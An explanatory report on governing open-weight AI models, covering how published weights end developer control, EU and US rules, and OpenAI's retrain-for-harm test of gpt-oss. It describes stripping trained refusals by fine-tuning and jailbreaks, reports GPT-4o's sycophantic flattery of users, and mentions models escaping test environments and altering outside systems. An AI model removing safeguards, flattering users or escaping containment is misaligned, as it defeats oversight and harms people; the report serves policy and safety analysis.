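# Pre-release duties as a replacement for ongoing control in rules for open-weight AI models

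## What control is lost when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released such models. With most leading commercial systems, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so every request passes through machines the developer controls.

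Many AI safety duties assume that the developer still controls the model after release. They require a developer to watch for misuse, block abusive users, repair faults and, if necessary, switch the model off. These powers make up ongoing control, and a developer that publishes a model's weights loses them over every copy that someone else holds. Some proposals therefore replace duties that need ongoing control with release-time duties, which a developer must meet before publication.

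### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to what the developer wants, then saves the weights as a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, and fits in 61 gigabytes, small enough for a single data-centre chip. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

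"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers who publish a model's weights usually withhold its training data and training code.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional examples. It starts from the existing weights, so it needs far less data, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. A hospital can fine-tune a model to draft medical notes, a university can adapt one to a minority language, and someone else can use the same procedure to make one that helps with malware.

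A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such refusals. They can also leave knowledge out, for instance by removing hazardous virology papers from the training data. The most common safeguards outside the weights are filters, programs that check a request before it reaches the model and an answer before it reaches the user.

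Anyone who holds the weights can get past both external safeguards and those built into the model. Removing an external filter takes no skill, because a person running the model at home can leave out the filter program. Removing a refusal takes slightly more work. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, and retraining on examples of compliance changes them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current methods can be undone with dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes. Missing knowledge is harder to get around because the weights contain nothing to reactivate, but a user can still train the knowledge in or paste a textbook passage alongside the question.

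Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. People can also misuse a model without technical ability, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the altered model for others to run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist.

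Users can also get around the safeguards on hosted models. They find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken refusals. But a developer that hosts its model has a chance to notice these methods and block them.

### Four functions of ongoing control

Most lists of the powers a developer loses by publishing a model's weights reduce to much the same set: seeing misuse, restricting users, correcting the model and withdrawing it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists four powers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model.

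Seeing how the model is used comes first because the other functions depend on it. A host can log requests, run automatic detectors over them and investigate accounts with unusual activity. Its view is far from complete, because some misuse is hard to spot, such as when a user breaks a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and the host knows little about what customers do with the answers. Once the model runs on other people's machines, the developer receives no requests, so it cannot count abuses or trace them to a person, and it has less to learn from when it designs the next model.

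A model's host can give users different levels of access. It can check identities, cap requests, ban accounts, or reserve a sensitive ability for vetted laboratories. Publishing the weights for download gives everyone the same access. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, observed that such licences can be hard to enforce.

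When a company that hosts a model corrects a fault, every user gets the correction, whether or not they want it. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Careful businesses may switch, but someone who downloaded the model because of the fault has good reason to keep the old file.

A host can withdraw a model entirely by ending service. A developer that has published weights can take down its own download page and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, which slows the spread and deters casual users. But it cannot reach copies on private disks or copies passed directly between users. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

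### A rollback, and a release without one

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 illustrates these functions. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. An update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

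OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days from first exposure to full withdrawal.

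The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. It discovered the fault once people were using the model, and could then act on it.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights, after testing versions it had retrained to be harmful. Its model card warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models and that OpenAI would be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same sycophancy as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published repaired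 weights and a warning, but each holder of the old weights would have decided whether to replace them.

The GPT-4o case provides little evidence of how well a host catches a determined criminal, because sycophancy was a flaw in the model's default behaviour that reached ordinary users. A rollback also does nothing for people the model has already harmed.

Withdrawal can serve governments as well as developers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. A host can therefore switch a model off while the facts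 are still in dispute and switch it back on later, which is not possible once the weights are published. The shutdown also left every customer without the models for more than two weeks, including those who had done nothing wrong.

### What the release-time duties are meant to replace

Four duties recur in the proposals, and each answers mainly to one lost function.

- An adversarial fine-tuning test, in which testers retrain a model for harmful tasks and then measure what it can do, stands in for seeing misuse: the developer has to find out beforehand what it will be unable to observe afterwards.
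- A duty to build in tamper resistance, meaning that removing a safeguard by changing the model itself takes a great deal of effort, stands in for restricting users, because the safeguard has to hold against people whom nobody can ban.
- Staged release widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored service to published weights, and delayed release holds the weights back until a set time or event; both stand in for correction by leaving a period in which the developer can still repair what it finds.
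- A lower capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a rule requires extra safeguards or bars release, stands in for withdrawal by keeping back a model that the developer could not recall.

Pre-release duties only loosely match the ongoing control they replace. Staged release preserves all four functions until the last stage, which ends them together. A capability threshold depends on tests to show whether a model exceeds it. The duties all rest on a forecast, whereas ongoing control can respond to events. They also make publication a separate decision. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 does this explicitly, with one approval for hosted service and another for releasing weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

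### What openness offers in return

A ban on open weights would avoid these problems but sacrifice considerable benefits, including outside scrutiny. Researchers who hold the weights can check a developer's claims against the model's actual behaviour and look for biases and security flaws. They can also attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Some safety research, particularly interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations), depends on this access. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable of its day.

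Local use matters most to people with sensitive data or poor connections. A clinic or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending records to the developer, and no supplier can cut it off the way Anthropic's customers were cut off in June 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Published weights also help competition by letting smaller firms, universities and poorer countries build on that spending.

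The most disputed benefit of open weights is their use in cyber defence. Tse and colleagues argue that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own infrastructure, which speeds up the search for vulnerabilities and the response to attacks. Zhang doubts that this will give defenders the advantage, because they have to guard against every exploit while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and cites early polling of experts that favours attackers in the short term. Neither argument establishes whether a particular model would help defenders more than attackers, which depends in large part on how fast defenders can put it to use.

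The benefits of open weights come from the same properties that end the developer's ongoing control. A clinic can use the model privately because the developer can't see what it does with it, and users who are free to adapt a model can also remove its refusals. Release-time duties therefore burden legitimate users as well as the developer. Leaving virology out of the training data also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and a six-month delay keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers.

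### When a substitute succeeds

A pre-release duty adequately replaces ongoing control if it keeps expected harm about as low as ongoing control would have. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. The comparison is with a real hosted service, where some jailbreaks succeed and some abuse goes undetected, so the duty doesn't have to eliminate harm.

It can still be a demanding standard. Suppose a fault does the same damage every day that people use the faulty model. A host that finds and removes it in five days, as OpenAI did, limits the damage to five days' worth. If published copies stay in use for 500 days, a release-time duty has to make the fault a hundred times less likely, or a hundred times less damaging per day, to keep the expected damage the same. The 500 days are invented, and real misuse doesn't happen at a steady rate, but the example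 shows why a good pre-release test may not be enough.

Two other comparisons are easy to confuse with this one. The first concerns marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. Marginal risk can be low merely because something equally dangerous is already in circulation, in which case the duties may have achieved nothing. NTIA, which used the concept, cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the second comparison, weighing the gains in privacy, cost and independence from local use against the loss of monitoring and recall. A society might reasonably decide that the gains justify the loss even for a model whose safeguards are poor substitutes for those controls, but it would then be accepting more harm for the sake of the benefits.

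Regulators also need assurance, meaning justified confidence that harm from a model will stay below an accepted level. A low estimate of harm provides little assurance if it rests on weak tests. Regulators have to judge a duty by the harm it prevents rather than by how much developers spend on it, because a developer can spend as much on pre-release work as a competitor spends on monitoring and still publish a model whose refusals someone else can remove in minutes.

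## Which rules and proposals ask for more before release?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are both in force and apply to open-weight models, mostly through duties that apply equally to hosted services. Neither sets a separate test for publishing a model's weights. A European code that developers can choose whether to sign addresses retraining and staged access most directly. The US federal government reviews some powerful models before release but has reportedly left out open-weight models. The voluntary framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is the fullest attempt to rewrite safety procedures for published weights.

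### The EU AI Act

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts its heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". This is the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale damage to, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

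The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. From then on, a developer that publishes weights has the same legal duties as one that hosts its model.

Article 55 of the Act requires a developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The article does not mention retraining, staged access or the publication of weights.

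### What the EU code adds before publication

Much of the detail is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter dates from July 2025. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, says most of the relevant companies have signed it.

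A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

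The Code's testing rules come close to requiring an adversarial fine-tuning test. Testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", where elicitation means technical work to bring out the most a model can do, and the Code names fine-tuning as one method. If the plausible attackers include people who could retrain published weights, testers who only write prompts do not meet this standard. Testers must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must take part unless the developer searches and finds none who qualify, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

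The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. This requires tamper resistance, but the Code doesn't define "sufficiently" with a threshold, such as the number of retraining steps a safeguard must survive or the amount an attacker would have to spend. A strict regulator could therefore reject any dangerous open-weight model that relies on trained refusals, since fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove them, while a lenient one could accept the best method currently available.

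The Code gives staged release as one example of a safeguard but doesn't require it. Staging can mean admitting only vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, or "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A signatory that can justify the risk in another way may release the parameters immediately.

The Code doesn't set a lower capability threshold for published weights, but one of its rules can have a similar effect. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case people bypass or disable its safeguards. This is much more likely with published weights, so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

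The reporting timetable suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office its safety report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can first send an interim report that justifies the release, then the full report up to 15 business days after release. An open-weight model may therefore have been public for three weeks by the time officials find a serious gap in the full report.

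### Monitoring duties after publication

The Code still requires open-weight developers to carry out "appropriate" monitoring of their models after release, and it lists methods they can choose from. Some methods, such as logging what users type, require a hosted service, but a developer without one can still collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, support outside research, or search malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. A company that publishes weights and also runs its own service must monitor the service.

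An open-weight developer can therefore comply using indirect evidence, which is less informative than a host's logs because it depends on someone noticing the misuse. Incident reporting has the same weakness. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms, but these periods begin only when the company learns that its model played a part.

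The Code also ends the monitoring duty when the developer retires the model from the market. Read literally, this would let a developer end the duty by taking down its download page while thousands of copies stayed in use. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the remedies for unacceptable risk, but neither would reach those copies.

Duties to protect a model's weights from theft end when the developer publishes them. Samwald and colleagues also exempt any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Their exemption reflects marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. One company's decision to publish can therefore reduce the security that other companies must maintain.

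### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A recent EU law postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

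The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The companies' names are not public. Officials asked how developers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to a report by the news site Euractiv relayed in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A separate set of requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

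These are all requests for information, which can precede a formal investigation. They do not yet show how the office will interpret "sufficiently robust" for published weights. The European Commission says its preferred first step is technical discussions with companies. That approach suits a hosted model because the developer can change it while the discussions continue.

The office would have to step in before an open-weight model is published to make a difference, but the Code gives it little information by then. A signatory must finalise its general safety framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days, but it does not have to share the model's own test results until release day.

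### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. In its June 2026 proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic notes that California and New York already require developers to publish system cards, which are reports on individual models, and a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks.

Publishing weights counts as deployment under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and a public download allows all of these. Sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it is exempt, so sending weights to outside testers does not trigger the duties that come with deployment.

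A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role in them. The law doesn't specify how to test a model or what result would bar its release. A developer can comply by publishing the weights and the report at the same time, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release.

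SB 53 goes somewhat beyond disclosure, because the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The law doesn't require a developer to promise that it will retrain and test every open-weight model before release, but a developer that includes this promise in its framework has to keep it.

Size limits narrow the law further. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. Even at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about the chip's top speed at the usual precision, the total would be roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴. That is less than a tenth of SB 53's threshold and also below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the Commission can designate smaller models. OpenAI was concerned enough about misuse to test a version retrained for harm before release, but neither threshold would have required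 this.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined deployment broadly enough to include publishing weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the bar on deployment and brought the bill close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

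Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The state will be the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that skipped tests it had promised. But an annual audit doesn't have to come before any particular release, so the auditor may not discover the skipped tests until the weights have been public for months.

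### SB 1047, California's vetoed bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Open-source developers had objected to early drafts because they could not switch off copies on other people's machines. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the duty in the final text to training runs and models "controlled by a developer", including modified versions the developer controlled.

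That amendment removed an impossible duty, but open-weight developers were still responsible for what others did with their models. Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer also had to take reasonable care over safeguards and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. These duties extended to "derivatives", which included copies that other people had fine-tuned using less than a set amount of computing power.

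SB 1047's pre-release duties compensated for a shutdown duty that ended once the model was published. A developer whose model was harmless as published but dangerous after cheap retraining could have broken the law. Critics saw this as open-ended responsibility for what strangers did. Supporters could answer that cheap retraining is foreseeable and that the developer can prevent the result only before publishing. Newsom's stated objection was instead that the bill singled out large and expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

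### The US federal review and its exemption

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses risks export controls or other intervention.

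The administration has disclosed little about how the review works. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reports that the review "apparently excludes open weight models", both Chinese ones and American ones such as those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. MacCarthy partly attributes the exclusion to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared that officials would restrict Chinese open models.

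The argument for ending the exemption is that a model doesn't become safer when its developer decides to publish its weights. In 2026 Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from tests that Muse Spark 1.1 would face, and adds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment. The exemption may also encourage companies to avoid review by publishing weights, the one form of release they can't reverse.

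Defenders of the exemption reply that users can strip an open model's safeguards in minutes, so a government test of the model as published reveals little about the version a criminal would run. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of hosted models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. This understates the difference, because a host can inspect fine-tuning jobs and close accounts. A more convincing answer would be to have reviewers retrain the model before testing it, so that they measure what criminals could actually get.

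The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. A review has little effect unless the government can stop a model that fails it. The technology journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would stop law-abiding companies while others downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that US law can be enforced against the download platforms and cloud companies that most users depend on, and that international cooperation would have to deal with the rest. His reply is stronger for a review before publication, when an American developer still has the only copies, than for a ban afterwards.

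The exemption also protects small companies that build on open models from delays and uncertainty. MacCarthy agrees that these models help competition and that banning them would be a mistake. Limiting the review to the most capable models would address much of this concern, since few small companies train them.

### Amodei's legislative principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" in a July 2026 statement for the company. Amodei wrote it during a dispute over whether Anthropic wanted to ban open weights, and opposed a ban. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from testing. Amodei accepted that open weights may carry more risk but wanted each model tested to find out.

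*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) summarises how they would work. Companies would assess each leading model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check it for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run, and an expert agency could stop models that crossed capability thresholds without safety and security to match.

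These principles would go well beyond current American law if applied to open-weight models. Officials could refuse publication in advance, which is the only time a refusal is fully effective. The condition of matching safety would probably restrict open-weight developers more than hosts. A host can cite account bans, filters and monitoring as safeguards for a dangerous capability, but an open-weight developer can count only safeguards that remain in the weights after release. The same rule could therefore allow a model to be offered as a hosted service but prohibit the release of its weights.

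Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An open-weight developer has to take most of that care before release. A court might ask whether the company tested what its model could do after retraining, and passing an official test would not be a complete defence.

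### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, is voluntary guidance for open-weight models. It adapts a general framework for advanced AI by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many procedures in the general framework assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or reverse its release. For each of the general framework's six stages (identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the process), Tse and colleagues identify the procedures that need such control and propose substitutes that don't.

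In the risk-reduction stage, the general framework relies on three controls for models of intermediate risk: checking customers' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. A developer loses all three when it publishes weights. Tse and colleagues move part of the work to before training, when the developer can filter dangerous material out of the data. They assign identity checks and monitoring to the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that run it.

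Risk analysis also changes, because an open-weight developer has to consider the many versions of a model that other people might make, while the developer of a hosted model can test the product as customers will use it. Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to simulate attacks that alter the model by retraining it, editing its weights directly or merging it with another model. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights. A change in the form of release should trigger new tests of whatever it affects, so a company that later decided to publish a hosted model could not rely on results from the hosted service.

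Developers should do some of the analysis before training begins, including estimating how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. Research that Tse and colleagues cite found that this difference grows with the size of the model, so training a larger model also increases the risk of publishing it later.

Monitoring is the hardest control to replace. The framework suggests tracking modified versions on public platforms, sharing warnings between organisations and studying abuse of similar hosted models for clues. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these methods don't restore the developer's view of how people use its model. The framework also leaves unresolved who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm. It has its own lower danger thresholds and release categories for open weights.

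Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. This omission is questionable because, even if open release does not make loss of control more likely, it removes shutting down the model as one of the main ways to end it.

No regulator enforces the framework, and Z.AI helped write guidance that applies to its own products. But the company has followed at least part of it. It let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

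The table matches each instrument to the four release-time duties.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial fine-tuning test | Tamper resistance | Staged or delayed release | Lower capability threshold for publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adversarial testing required; retraining not mentioned | Only a general duty to reduce risk | Not required | None |
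| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Required where likely attackers could retrain the model | "Sufficiently robust", with no figure | Suggested as one option | None, but the safety margin can have a similar effect |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | Not required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Disclosure of the developer's approach | Disclosure of the developer's approach | Not required | None |
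| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028, not tied to a release | No set standard | No set period | No set level |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Assessment had to cover fine-tuned copies | Reasonable care | Not required | Release barred at unreasonable risk, open or hosted |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Open weights reportedly excluded | Open weights reportedly excluded | Up to 30 days' early access, open weights reportedly excluded | Open weights reportedly excluded |
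| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Official testing; method left to the agency or licensed testers | Safety must match capability | Government could block release | Thresholds depend on safeguards, so could bind open weights sooner |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Voluntary guidance | Recommended | Recommended as a target for testing | Recommended for intermediate risk | Recommended |

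## How is a model tested after being retrained for harm?

An adversarial fine-tuning test examines a model after it has been retrained for harm, while most safety tests examine the version its developer releases. The EU Code gives no procedure for such a test, and Casper and colleagues note that the field has no standard one. The fullest public example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

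### The procedure

Testers start by choosing the harm. OpenAI tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss for biology and for hacking. They left out AI research because the model was far from the danger level and a little extra training was unlikely to get it there. Testers then choose a measurable substitute for each harm. They can't let a novice try to build a pathogen, so they measure skills needed to build one, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

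Testers also have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled group with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A group that could do that would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

The testers then train a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal and a lack of ability look the same in a score. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. OpenAI's retrained version refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on a general science test. The science test checks for damage from clumsy retraining, which can make a model seem safer than it is.

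Removing refusals shows what the model can already do. Testers then train it further in the dangerous field to find out what abilities an attacker could add. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for this, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Testers have to keep the final test questions out of this training, or the score will partly measure memorization.

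Attackers also use tools, so OpenAI gave the biology version a web browser and the hacking version a browser and a command line. The testers blocked sites that contained answers to published test questions to keep the models from looking them up.

Finally, the testers score the retrained model and compare it with human experts, which gives an idea of how dangerous it is in absolute terms, or with models that anyone can already download, which gives an estimate of marginal risk. OpenAI made both comparisons for its retrained gpt-oss and also compared it with o3, its own hosted model. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too.

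### What OpenAI found in biology

OpenAI trained the biology version on public and in-house question sets and on laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. The testers added these faulty procedures because early experiments showed that the model trailed experts most at finding such errors.

The table gives the main results for both fields, drawn from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card.

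| Test | Expert benchmark | Retrained gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the benchmark | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Within about a point |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both | Lower |
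| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the benchmark | Lower |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None measured | Little better than before retraining | 3 points lower |
| Break-ins to five simulated networks, without hints | None measured | 0% | Same, 0% |

The retrained model beat the expert benchmark on written questions about biological threats but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not help.

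The two accounts differ slightly on the multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained model one point ahead of o3, while o3 comes first in the model card. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

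OpenAI's own comparison covered R1-0528 and two other Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, but its lead was clear only on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, at least one of the others came close. OpenAI did not retrain these competitors or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little.

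The study also gave an early indication of how well leaving knowledge out of training data works. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that cut, and then compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no visible effect.

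### What OpenAI found in cybersecurity

For hacking, the testers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model got 12 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as a solution.

Retraining hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not use its browser 74 percent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent of cases. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. The testers also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and select from several next steps, but no method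 added more than four percentage points.

The simulated networks were harder because the model had to chain several steps, as a real intruder would. No model broke into any of them without hints.

These results are for gpt-oss, a model from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A developer could not reasonably cite the gpt-oss scores as evidence about a model released today.

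### How the results entered the release decision

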